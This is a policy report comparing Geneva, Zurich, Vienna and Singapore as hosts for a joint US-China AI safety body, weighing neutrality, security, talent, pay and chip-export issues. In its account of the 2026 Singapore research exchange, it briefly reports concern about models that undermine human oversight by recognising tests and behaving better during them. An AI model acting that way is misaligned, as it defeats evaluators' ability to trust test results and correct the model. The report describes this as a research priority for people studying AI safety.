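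In 2006, governments set up a center by treaty to share information about piracy in Asian waters, and it may be a closer model. The United States and China are both members. Each country names a contact office and reports attacks on ships, and the center rates the severity of the attacks and sends out warnings. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents needs similar contacts and categories. But countries easily agree to oppose piracy, and a government loses little by reporting an attack on a ship, whereas reporting an AI incident might embarrass one of its leading companies.

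Singapore also has experience hosting short, delicate meetings. The leaders of China and Taiwan met there in 2015 for the first time since 1949. Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un of North Korea there in 2018, and Singapore paid about S$16 million of the cost.

In one well-known exception to its good record on admitting guests, Singapore refused entry in 2006 to 27 activists whom the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had accredited for their annual meetings there. Paul Wolfowitz, then president of the World Bank, complained that this broke Singapore's agreement with the organizers, and the government let in 22 of the activists. An AI body that wants to invite activists as well as officials should secure their right of entry in its headquarters agreement.

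### The scientific exchange of 2025

On April 26, 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which problems AI safety researchers should work on first. Many were already in the city for a leading machine-learning conference that week. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda covering general-purpose AI.

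Eight scientists planned the meeting. Three worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two at the Mila institute in Montreal and one at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They based a draft on existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British AI safety institute. Everyone at the meeting received the draft, and the organizers revised it through several rounds of comments. Two of the five people coordinating the writing came from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that oversees telecommunications and promotes the digital economy.

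The agenda has three parts. Risk assessment covers ways to measure what a model can do and how much harm it might cause, along with secure facilities where outsiders could test a model without being able to steal it. Development covers how to specify the behavior people want, build a system that behaves that way and check the result. Control covers monitoring a system once it is in use and stepping in when something goes wrong.

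Song and colleagues also identify "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors would gain from sharing. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share information about air safety. Their examples include risk thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities and some verification methods. Their argument is close to that of Rendall and colleagues, who argue that no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, but it adds a useful list of topics.

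The agreement was fairly easy to reach because the organizers left out policy. Contributors spoke for themselves and not for their employers, and nobody had to promise money or access to a model. The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but nobody from a large Chinese technology company.

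### What changed in 2026

That gap had closed by the second exchange, on May 18 and 19, 2026, three days after Trump and Xi finished their summit in Beijing. The new edition, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has contributors from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Huawei has been under American trade restrictions since 2019, so few documents have input from both its staff and Anthropic's.

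China's part in running the exchange also grew. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese organizations, compared with two of the eight planners in 2025. Four came from American organizations, three from Singapore and two from Mila. The meeting's small secretariat combined IMDA officials with staff from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. This is about as close as anyone has come to a joint US-China secretariat for AI, although neither government formally ran it.

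No US federal agency appears on either list of contributors. Both include government safety institutes or AI offices from Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU, and the 2026 list adds the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry. American scientists and companies evidently trust Singapore enough to come, but the exchange is much weaker evidence that the US government does.

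More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the second exchange, and the organizers used the same drafting and revision method. The main structural change is a fourth part on societal resilience, which means preparing hospitals, power grids and other systems for misuse and failures that prevention does not stop. Bengio and colleagues added it because incidents had increased. They write that new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

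They also name three priorities that had become more pressing over the year:

- The growing misuse of AI for cyberattacks and sexual abuse images, and its possible use for biological weapons.
- The safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Bengio and colleagues put these 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.
- Models that undermine human oversight, for instance by recognizing a test and behaving better during it.

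Open-weight models are a sensitive subject for Chinese companies, and Alibaba is one of the largest publishers of them. The 2026 edition recommends that before releasing such a model, developers find out what it could do if someone deliberately retrained it to cause harm. Adopting this practice would be a real step for Alibaba, but one employee's contribution does not commit the company.

A companion report covers AI agents, which can act on other computer systems as well as produce text. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, recording what it does and making sure people can interrupt it. For each, it describes rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU alongside technical practices that companies already use. Some principles are ready for shared standards, but others, especially those for large groups of agents, still need basic research.

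Two of the research topics would directly help a verification body: shared reporting of serious incidents, and hardware that would let a company, or even a state, prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. Belfield's cryptographic challenges to chips are meant to provide that kind of proof. American and Chinese experts have thus agreed that such tools are worth developing, but they have not agreed to install any.

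### The AI safety institute

Singapore has an AI safety institute, which neither Switzerland nor Austria had when the international network of such institutes began. In 2024 the government gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research center at Nanyang Technological University. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts the center's setup funding at $37 million in 2022 and describes research as its main activity. The paper leaves open whether the center had become a close equivalent of the British and American institutes, because there was not yet enough information to judge.

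It has since done real testing in the network's joint exercises, and an international testing center could draw on this experience from the start. But China is outside the network and might reasonably ask for the center to be separate from the institute, with its own staff and computers.

### Laboratories and public money

OpenAI opened a regional office in Singapore in 2024. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company committed S$300 million (about $234 million) to the country's AI industry and announced an applied AI lab there, its first outside the United States. Google DeepMind also has a lab in Singapore, and by June Anthropic was advertising jobs there in finance, product support and economic research. Milli Chronicle's *Singapore emerges as neutral AI hub amid intensifying US-China tech rivalry* reports that Meta's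 Superintelligence Labs is there as well. The Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba also operate in Singapore and use it as a base for expanding abroad.

Much of this work is applied. OpenAI's lab will be a hub for engineers who work inside customers' businesses and adapt its models to their needs. A testing center could use some of their skills, but an AI safety lab would find fewer people whose job is to study how models work than the word "lab" suggests.

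Chinese startups come to Singapore to assure foreign clients that Beijing cannot access their data, Milli Chronicle reports. American companies come because they can bring in foreign staff more easily than at home. Singapore approves some work passes within days. A joint lab would benefit from the same speed, and from a city where English is the language of business and many people also speak Mandarin.

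The government is spending its own money as well. In January 2026 it published a national plan for AI research and development, with S$1 billion (about US$780 million) for infrastructure and skills. That would pay for a good research program, but it is a small fraction of the computing budget proposed for a European "CERN for AI". The government also plans an AI industrial park called Kampong AI, with offices and housing for startups, which is due to open in 2028.

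Public researchers also use models from both countries. AI Singapore has built its language models for Southeast Asia on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. This makes engineering sense and keeps the program from depending on a single foreign supplier.

### The sale and return of Manus

In April 2026 the Chinese government unwound Meta's acquisition of Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore, which showed how little such a move can change. Manus makes an AI agent that can write an app or research a market by itself. Its founders started the business in Wuhan and Beijing, and when the agent appeared in March 2025, Chinese state media and commentators called the company the next DeepSeek, after China's best-known AI lab. That summer Manus moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm O'Melveny,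 says the company dismantled its Chinese operations, but Ang reports that it still had a presence in China.

Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for a reported price of more than $2 billion (Fortune, 2025). Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). China's commerce ministry announced on January 8 that it was assessing the deal (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*). On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told everyone involved to withdraw.

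The one-sentence order gave no reasons. The office that reviews foreign investments for national security risks issued it under rules that took effect in 2021. According to O'Melveny, this was the first time China had used these rules to undo a completed deal. The order referred to the Manus "project" and did not name a company, probably so that it would apply wherever the parent company, Butterfly Effect, was legally based.

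Zhou (2026), writing from a law firm in Beijing, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that Chinese regulators look at the substance of a business more than at where its holding company is registered. If its technology, engineers and data came largely from China, they may treat it as Chinese. Zhou suspects that they also saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape their rules. Without official reasons, this is an informed guess, but it fits what happened.

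Beijing could not simply cancel shares in a Singaporean company, but it had power over people in China. Manus executives reportedly faced limits on leaving the country during the review, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). Meta maintained that the purchase was legal but unwound it anyway. At the beginning of June, it blocked Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026).

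Manus's early investors planned to buy it back from Meta for $2 billion, and the company considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus warned in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete some of the data users had generated since December 29, partly to satisfy regulators. By October it was independent again and had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the investment and Tencent also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

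For an AI lab, the lesson is mostly about China, because Beijing acted on Manus's Chinese origins and could have done the same if the company had moved to Zurich or Vienna. A Chinese engineer who joined a joint lab in any of these cities might need permission to leave China, and might bring meththat China restricts as technology exports. Singapore has an added difficulty because so many Chinese startups have already moved there, and officials in Beijing may well associate any new group of AI researchers leaving for Singapore with Manus.

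### Chips that pass through Singapore

American officials worry about technology moving in the other direction. Nvidia, the main maker of advanced AI chips, reported that Singapore accounted for 22% of its global chip revenue, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says this is because most chips sold to companies in Singapore go straight to other countries. This is normal for a trading center, but it makes it harder to tell where the chips end up.

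The United States had been adding Singaporean companies to its trade blacklist since at least January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2025). In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies over the purchase of servers. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use the equipment.

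The largest case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company headquartered in Singapore. It allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries elsewhere in the region, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. American officials inspected its goods and documents in Singapore in June 2025, with the Singaporean government's help. Indonesian officials who raided a subsidiary in 2026 found server racks with the chips missing. Singapore's own investigation was still open that November, according to *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026).

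On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring a license to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, saying that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule also restricted what overseas data centers can rent to Chinese customers. Wong replied the next day that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against businesses that used the country to get around them. He offered to help American officials carry out more checks.

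Two weeks later, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's senior official for economic affairs, took a friendlier tone, saying that he wanted Singapore to set the standard for trusted AI data centers (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). He praised its cooperation and promised that trustworthy users would keep their access to American technology. But he also said that officials need to know not only where a chip is installed but also "who can use it from the other side of the world".

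Helberg's point applies to any verification body. An inspector can count the chips in a building and still miss a customer in another country who rents them over the internet. Singapore is gaining practical experience with this problem, which would help if it hosted an agency for checking compliance with AI agreements. But to Beijing, the same cooperation looks like a host government opening local companies to American inspectors. China would want a written guarantee that no country's officials could enter the agency's premises without the agency's consent.

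The license rule also puts Singapore at a disadvantage to the Swiss cities and Vienna, because neither Switzerland nor Austria is among the five countries. A lab in Singapore would have to apply for a license for its chips even before asking whether Chinese staff could use them. Washington could exempt a lab it had helped to found, and Helberg's remarks suggest that it might be willing to.

### A gray zone for technology

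Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thinks the city's popularity with both sides is a risk. According to Milli Chronicle, he warns that other governments may come to see Singapore as a gray zone for technology transfers and respond with new restrictions. Events in 2026 largely support his warning. China acted against a company it thought was transferring Chinese technology to an American buyer, and the United States acted against a route by which American chips might reach China.

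An intergovernmental AI body would be in a different position from these companies. Manus moved to Singapore partly to reach foreign capital, and it had no agreement with Beijing about what it could take with it. The founders of an AI body would negotiate its location, membership and work in advance. If the United States and China both signed its treaty, neither could easily claim that the body was set up to evade its laws. Nobody could buy the body, and Singapore's law on international organizations allows the government to protect its premises, records and staff from local courts and police, which no startup can expect.

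This reply works for Singapore's own laws, but immunity there would not exempt a Chinese engineer from China's exit rules or an American chip from US licensing. APEC and the piracy center have never faced this problem because their staff handle trade reports and shipping alerts. The treaty for an AI lab would have to include promises from Beijing to let Chinese researchers leave and from Washington to license the chips and let those researchers use them. A body that only arranged talks could do without these promises, as the two scientific exchanges did.

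## How much frontier AI talent each host could draw on

A joint lab would need good people to hire as well as permission to travel. Frontier AI talent means researchers and engineers who could build, test or study the most capable models at the level of the leading companies. Nobody counts these people directly, and counts of wider groups vary enormously. For the United States, BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow’s AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) gives 488,000 AI workers, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors. The data firm Digital Science counts 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States and 51,000 in China, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

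The candidate host states all have small pools of frontier AI talent by every available measure, and Austria's is by far the smallest. A lab in any of them would probably have to recruit most of its senior staff from abroad.

### What the counts include

Stanford HAI's figures for authors and inventors come from Zeki, a firm that finds people through their published research, datasets and models. This method misses people at secretive companies, and it includes many who work on medical images or ordinary software and have little to do with frontier models. Zeki does not cover China, and Stanford HAI's list leaves out Austria.

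A narrower measure uses papers at NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference. The Economist counted papers at the December 2025 conference by where the lead author worked, meaning the first author named, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). The count covers all six countries in this report. But first authors are often doctoral students, and someone who led two papers is counted twice. The Economist adds that Chinese academics may need conference papers for promotion, while much of America's best talent works at companies that keep their research secret. The count therefore probably overstates China's talent and understates that of the United States.

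| Country | Main AI cluster | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | NeurIPS 2025 lead authors | Lead authors per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Zurich | 9,980 | 110.5 | 129 | 14.3 |
| Austria | Vienna | Not listed | Not listed | 25 | 2.7 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 6,610 | 109.5 | 157 | 26.0 |
| United States | San Francisco Bay Area | 220,520 | 64.8 | 1,810 | 5.3 |
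| Britain | London | 34,370 | 49.6 | 230 | 3.3 |
| China | Beijing | Not covered | Not covered | 2,152 | 1.5 |

*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, covers all NeurIPS authors, not just first authors. It finds that 41% work in China and 34% in the United States, whereas in 2022 the United States led by 46% to 27%. Singapore's two main universities rose to 13th and 16th among the leading institutions, and ETH Zurich dropped off the list. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, notes that the researchers reported their own career histories. The study traced about 10,000 of the 25,677 authors, and people who keep their profiles up to date may differ from those who don't.

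Recent counts by city are scarce. Singapore's national figures need no adjustment because it is a single city, but Switzerland's include researchers in Lausanne as well as Zurich, and Britain's include those in Oxford and Cambridge as well as London. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) covers every accepted NeurIPS paper and identifies Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. Brookings' *The Beijing dilemma* covers 2.2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2019 and finds that Beijing has had the largest AI workforce of any city for more than two decades. London was among the 20 cities with the most citations, and Singapore apparently was too, but Zurich and Vienna were not.

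Staff numbers at frontier companies would be more useful to a lab than any of these counts, but the companies rarely publish them by city. New models' country of origin is a rough substitute. Stanford HAI attributes 50 notable models from 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and one to Britain, and lists none of the three candidate host states. However, Google's researchers in Zurich may well have worked on models that count as American. Companies produced about 92% of the year's notable models, so counts of academic papers miss much of the frontier work.

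Far fewer people specialize in AI safety. By a rough count, 600 people worldwide did technical AI safety research full-time in 2025, and 500 more worked on policy and other non-technical questions. Safety papers at the main conferences have multiplied, so the field has probably grown since then. The total also depends on whether it includes the many researchers at universities and companies who spend only part of their time on safety.

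### Why small countries rank high

Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI authors and inventors per person in the world because each has two strong technical universities, several company offices and fewer than ten million people. The Bay Area has far more AI researchers, but in a national ranking they are averaged over 340 million Americans. If a quarter of the American total worked in the Bay Area, which has nearly 8 million people, the region would have about 700 per 100,000, more than six times Singapore's rate. That quarter is an assumption, but even a much smaller share would put the Bay Area ahead.

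The ranking also depends on the measure. Switzerland ranks first for authors and inventors but last among the 15 countries Stanford HAI lists for AI patents per head, perhaps because foreign companies with Swiss offices file their patents elsewhere.

A lab has to fill a certain number of jobs, so the size of the talent pool matters more to it than the rate per head. A high rate does suggest good universities and a place where researchers like to live.

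### Hiring 150 senior researchers

If a lab wants 150 senior researchers, any it can't hire locally would have to move. A generous guess is that one in ten of a country's NeurIPS lead authors would be suitable and willing to join. Authors and inventors with PhDs form a wider pool. They make up about 44% of all authors and inventors in Switzerland, 36% in Singapore, 51% in Britain and 42% in the United States. A much smaller share of this pool would suit a frontier safety lab, so the table uses one in a hundred.

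| Country | 150 as a share of lead authors | Number who must move if 1 in 10 joins | 150 as a share of authors and inventors with PhDs | Number who must move if 1 in 100 joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 116% | 137 | 3.4% | 106 |
| Austria | 600% | 147 | No figure | No figure |
| Singapore | 96% | 134 | 6.3% | 126 |
| Britain | 65% | 127 | 0.9% | 0 |
| United States | 8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
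| China | 7% | 0 | No figure | No figure |

Both guesses could be far off. If only one PhD holder in 200 joined, the Swiss lab would need 128 people from abroad instead of 106. The figures for the large countries also assume people will move within them. But Switzerland and Singapore score similarly on both measures, and a lab in either would have to bring in most of its senior staff from abroad. The same 150 people would equal a quarter of the world's full-time technical safety researchers as of 2025, so even a lab in San Francisco would probably have to train people from other fields.

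A joint lab would need people to move wherever it was. If it wanted 50 Americans, 50 Chinese and 50 others, about 100 people would have to come from the United States and China, however many qualified Swiss lived in Zurich. The local pool would matter mainly for the other 50 posts. Fifty people would equal 39% of Switzerland's lead authors, 32% of Singapore's and twice Austria's number. If appointments lasted two years, as many do at Laxenburg, the lab would also need to recruit about 50 new Americans and Chinese every year. That would be demanding, but the 25 Americans needed each year would equal only about 1.4% of the lead authors in the United States.

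### Persuading people to move

AI researchers move between countries less often than the field's international character might suggest. Stanford HAI measures how many leading authors and inventors arrive in a country minus how many leave. Over the latest year, its averages imply a net gain of about three people for Switzerland and 62 for Britain, and a net loss of 31 for Singapore. Because these are net figures, many people may have arrived in Singapore while slightly more left. Still, 100 extra arrivals at one lab would be a large change for Switzerland or Singapore.

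The United States still had a net gain of about 312, but that was 8% of its 2022 peak. Stan reports that the Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee for new visas under the main program for skilled foreign workers. Some researchers who would once have gone to California may now consider Zurich or Singapore instead.

Researchers already in the United States are harder to move. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up on a sample of 675 leading researchers from the 2019 NeurIPS conference to see where they had gone. The Economist reports that 87% of the Chinese-born researchers working in the United States in 2019 were still there in 2025.

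Money and visas may not be enough either. China has struggled to attract foreigners despite introducing a visa for scientists and offering large research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Chinese researchers who had recently gone home told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families had outweighed long hours and fierce competition. A lab in a neutral city could offer interesting work, but it would take Americans and Chinese away from their families.

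A lab set up to include Chinese researchers might also appeal to people who have faced suspicion in the United States. Some Chinese researchers at American AI meetings feel they must explain that they are not corporate spies, and Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China.

### Do clusters make researchers more productive?

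Scientists in a large cluster can change jobs easily and learn from people at other employers, which may make them more productive. The best-known evidence comes from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), which used records from 1971 to 2007 to follow 109,846 American inventors. It compared how many patents each produced in a year with the number of inventors in the same field and city. The ten largest computer science clusters had 69% of the country's inventors in that field.

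Inventors in clusters 10% larger had about 0.66% more patents each. Route Fifty (2019) gives the example of a computer scientist whose output rises by 12% after moving from a median-sized cluster to one larger than three-quarters of the others.

Ambitious inventors may simply choose big cities, so Moretti tested in two ways whether the clusters themselves made a difference. He followed inventors who moved, and he used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to isolate changes in cluster size that local conditions did not cause.

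Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, shows that both tests had serious errors. The test on movers did not use the change in cluster size that came from moving, and a coding mistake made the other test compare different cities instead of the same city over time. With both errors corrected, neither test shows a significant effect, though Wiebe acknowledges that mistakes in the data about who moved could be hiding a real one.

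The *American Economic Review*, which published Moretti's article, accepted Wiebe's comment. Wiebe's plainer account, *Moretti replication published in AER*, lists eight further problems. One correction suggests that larger clusters produce lower-quality patents, and another suggests that the link between cluster size and patent numbers is much stronger in the largest clusters. Wiebe advises readers not to change their minds much about clusters because of Moretti's article.

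Even the original estimate would not rule out a small city. It implies that researchers in a cluster ten times larger produce about 17% more. A lab of 150 in the smaller cluster could match one the same size in the larger cluster by hiring about 25 more people, if it could find them. Patents from before 2008 are a poor guide to AI safety research today, and they do not measure the early knowledge of new models that a distant lab would lack.

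### How Britain staffed a public institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is a useful test of whether a public body can recruit such people. The government set it up in 2023 in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, with senior people who previously led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. In a recruitment notice, *Misuse Red Team*, it calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team working to understand advanced AI risks. A joint lab with 150 senior researchers would therefore be unusually large, even for a rich government hiring near a major AI cluster.

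The institute needed an exception from normal civil service hiring. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AI specialists are used to starting a job within about a week of applying. British law normally requires fair and open competition for government posts but lets the commission make exceptions. The commission approved a class of jobs in advance, on condition that candidates passed technical and behavioral interviews, and then monitored how the institute used the exception. After this trial, the commission expanded the arrangement, and it has since offered it to other organizations.

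A joint lab would find it hard to hire this quickly if Washington and Beijing both examined every candidate. The two governments could instead agree in advance on the kinds of people the director may hire, as the commission did, and then review the appointments once or twice a year.

The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but some posts need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain and can require ten. A joint lab could not copy this system, because neither power would accept the other's vetting and the host's police would know little about an engineer who had just arrived from Hangzhou.

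Being in London made it easier for the institute to recruit, because DeepMind staff could join without moving and return to industry later. Zurich could offer a similar advantage on a smaller scale. A body in Vienna would have to recruit almost everyone with frontier experience from abroad.

### Pay

The AI Security Institute pays well for a public body. *Research Scientist*, an advertisement from DSIT, the department that runs the institute, offers £85,000 a year and a pension contribution of £24,624. The institute's salaries include a special allowance for technical talent on top of civil service pay, and in 2025 its most senior research posts paid up to about £145,000. By comparison, in June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year post elsewhere in London at £45,505 to £51,465.

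Frontier companies pay several times as much. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research jobs in San Francisco at base salaries from about $300,000 to more than $500,000, excluding shares. The institute has still attracted leading people, so some researchers evidently accept a large pay cut to do public work or influence policy.

Ang reports that large Chinese technology companies in Singapore offer people with AI doctorates between $150,000 and $273,000 a year. A lab there would have to beat those offers as well as American ones. University pay would not be enough in any candidate city. A postdoctoral researcher earns very roughly 100,000 francs at ETH Zurich and 70,000 euros at an Austrian university, less than a third of what a frontier company might pay the same person.

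An intergovernmental lab could offer higher take-home pay than the British institute for the same salary, because host states usually exempt the salaries of such organizations from income tax. Americans would benefit less because the United States taxes its citizens abroad, although some international organizations reimburse them for that tax.

The members could also pay researchers more. At $500,000 each, 150 researchers would cost $75 million a year, less than 1% of the annual computing budget that the Centre for Future Generations proposes for a European "CERN for AI". A lab that could afford frontier-scale computing could also afford good salaries, but one restricted to small public models might struggle to justify them. The members might also object to paying staff far more than their own civil servants earn.

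### What AI agents change

AI agents now do much of researchers' coding and routine experimental work. If they doubled each person's output, 75 people could do the work of 150. On the assumptions in the hiring example, a Swiss lab would then need 31 to 62 people from abroad instead of 106 to 137. But the remaining posts would be harder to fill, because agents save more time on running experiments than on deciding which ones to run.

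These savings depend on access to good agents. Company researchers can often use their employer's newest models before outsiders can. Ang reports that in June 2026 the US government barred non-US individuals from using Anthropic's powerful Mythos model. Under a similar rule, an American at a joint lab could use an agent that Swiss and Chinese colleagues could not. A lab that relied on open-weight models, which lag months behind the best closed ones, would have weaker agents and older models to study.

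AI agents therefore probably help a small host city, because a lab needs to attract fewer people, but they also make access to models more valuable. A lab of 75 people in Vienna with the newest agents could well do more than a lab of 150 in Zurich without them. Companies and governments decide who gets that access, and hiring more people would not change their decision.

The lab would also have to decide whose agents to trust. Officials in either country might doubt a safety finding that came mostly from a model made by a company in the other. The lab could give the same problem to agents from both countries and have its own staff investigate any differences in the results. It would then need enough American and Chinese researchers to check the work and vouch for it at home, even if the agents could run every experiment.

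## Neutrality weighed against talent

A lab in any of the four cities would have to bring in most of its senior staff, so its founders must decide how much talent to give up for a location both powers accept. Neutrality matters far more than local talent for a secretariat or a verification body, but a research lab may do more good near a large cluster of AI researchers, even if one power does not take part.

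### The four cities side by side

In this table, security means protection from spying and theft.

| | Geneva | Zurich | Vienna | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal neutrality | Strong: permanent neutrality since 1815 | Strong: the same Swiss law | Fairly strong: constitutional law of 1955, but EU duties limit it | None: non-alignment is only a policy |
| Alignment in practice | Leans West: adopted most EU sanctions on Russia, but not those over Xinjiang | Leans West: Swiss policy, plus American company labs | Leans further West: agreed to the Xinjiang sanctions | Closest to Washington: American forces use its bases, and it co-founded Pax Silica |
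| Existing bodies | Excellent for talks: UN office and about 180 missions | Very few: the embassies are in Bern | Excellent for verification: IAEA and test-ban organization | Modest: APEC secretariat and piracy center |
| Security | Fair: hackers have broken into UN servers there | Fair: few diplomats to give spies cover, but close ties to companies | Poor: many spies, and a weak law against spying on international bodies | Fair: good at tracing chips, but works with American inspectors |
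| Talent | Fair: EPFL is nearby, but few company labs | Best of the four: ETH, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Weakest: a small pool and no large company labs | Good: two strong universities, but mostly applied company work |

The judgment about Zurich's security is the least certain, because no international body with secrets like these has tried working there. Singapore's alignment is also arguable, since Chinese AI companies use the city as a base and Chinese scientists have helped run two safety meetings there. American and Chinese officials have met in all four cities, so none is plainly unacceptable.

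### Why adding up scores misleads

Scoring these judgments out of five and adding up the marks would be misleading, because a high mark for talent could offset a lack of neutrality. San Francisco's top mark for talent would largely make up for its zero on neutrality, but China would not give a list of its chips to an office there, however good the local engineers were.

Either the United States or China can refuse to join, however well a host city scores on other criteria. A shortage of talent, by contrast, is a matter of degree. A lab that fills 130 of its 150 posts does somewhat less work, and it can partly make up the difference with higher pay, short contracts or AI agents.

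Adding up the scores also gives hosts credit for extra neutrality that is of little use once both powers have joined. And because legal neutrality and alignment in practice overlap, including both counts much the same thing twice in Geneva's favor.

A government's veto can also be partial. It might join the body but keep its best people at home, or accept a city for talks but not for confidential records. Founders also have to choose a city before they know who will refuse, so they should treat acceptance as a probability.

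### A simple model

A site's expected value is the chance that both powers join times the value of the work with both, plus the chance that only one joins times the value with one. If neither joins, the value is zero.

The following numbers are invented to show how the model works. Suppose a research lab in a talent cluster such as the San Francisco Bay Area would be worth 100 if both powers took part and 50 if only one did. In a neutral city it would get 70% as much done, so it would be worth 70 with both powers and 35 with one.

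| | Neutral city | Talent cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both join | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that only one joins | 40% | 80% |
| Chance that neither joins | 20% | 10% |
| Value with both | 70 | 100 |
| Value with one | 35 | 50 |
| Expected value | 42 | 50 |

The neutral city scores 42, with 28 from the chance that both powers join and 14 from the chance that only one does. The cluster scores 50, with 10 from the first outcome and 40 from the second. The cluster scores higher even though it is only a quarter as likely to attract both powers, because a lab that only one power joins still does a lot of useful research.

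If the chance that neither joins stays at 20%, the neutral city draws level when the chance that both join reaches about 63%. That is a demanding threshold while the United States rejects global AI governance altogether. But the result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Neutral city | Talent cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 42 | 50 |
| A lab with one power is worth 30% of a lab with both, not 50% | 36.4 | 34 |
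| The neutral lab does 85% as much as the cluster lab, not 70% | 51 | 50 |
| The cluster has a 20% chance of both joining and 70% of only one | 42 | 55 |
| The chance that both join halves at each site, and only one joins instead | 35 | 47.5 |

The 85% figure is plausible. Moretti's original estimate implies roughly this for a cluster a tenth the size, and Wiebe's corrections make even a 15% gap doubtful. But a distant lab would also lose early access to new models.

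In the last row, if Washington or Beijing objects to the body itself, a neutral city can do little to bring both in, but the lab still has all the disadvantages of being far from the talent. Political hostility to a joint lab is therefore a reason to put it near a talent cluster, unless the founders expect the hostility to pass.

The model does not account for which power joins. A lab with only American members would probably have better access to frontier models than one with only Chinese members, so the two should not have the same value. A lab that only one power joined could also do harm if the other saw it as part of a race. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind in AI could make states quick to act in a crisis. A lab that published its safety findings would be less threatening than one that kept them secret, and its work would be more useful to the country that stayed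 out.

### Matching the city to the job

The other three bodies lose much more than a lab does if one power is missing, and they depend less on local researchers. This table keeps the same chances of joining and changes only the values, which are again hypothetical. The last column shows how likely both powers must be to join for the neutral city to match the cluster.

| Body | Neutral city: value with both / one | Cluster: value with both / one | Expected value, neutral city | Expected value, cluster | Break-even chance |
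|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | 100 / 5 | 100 / 5 | 42 | 14 | 11% |
| Verification body | 90 / 9 | 100 / 10 | 39.6 | 18 | 13% |
| Testing center | 80 / 24 | 100 / 30 | 41.6 | 34 | 26% |
| Research lab | 70 / 35 | 100 / 50 | 42 | 50 | 63% |

A secretariat for US-China talks is almost useless if one side is absent, and it needs no AI researchers. Neutral ground may matter less for a small bilateral office than this suggests, since the two governments have been content to hold their AI dialogue in each other's countries and could keep an office in each capital. For a secretariat with many member states, Geneva is the best choice because their diplomats are already there.

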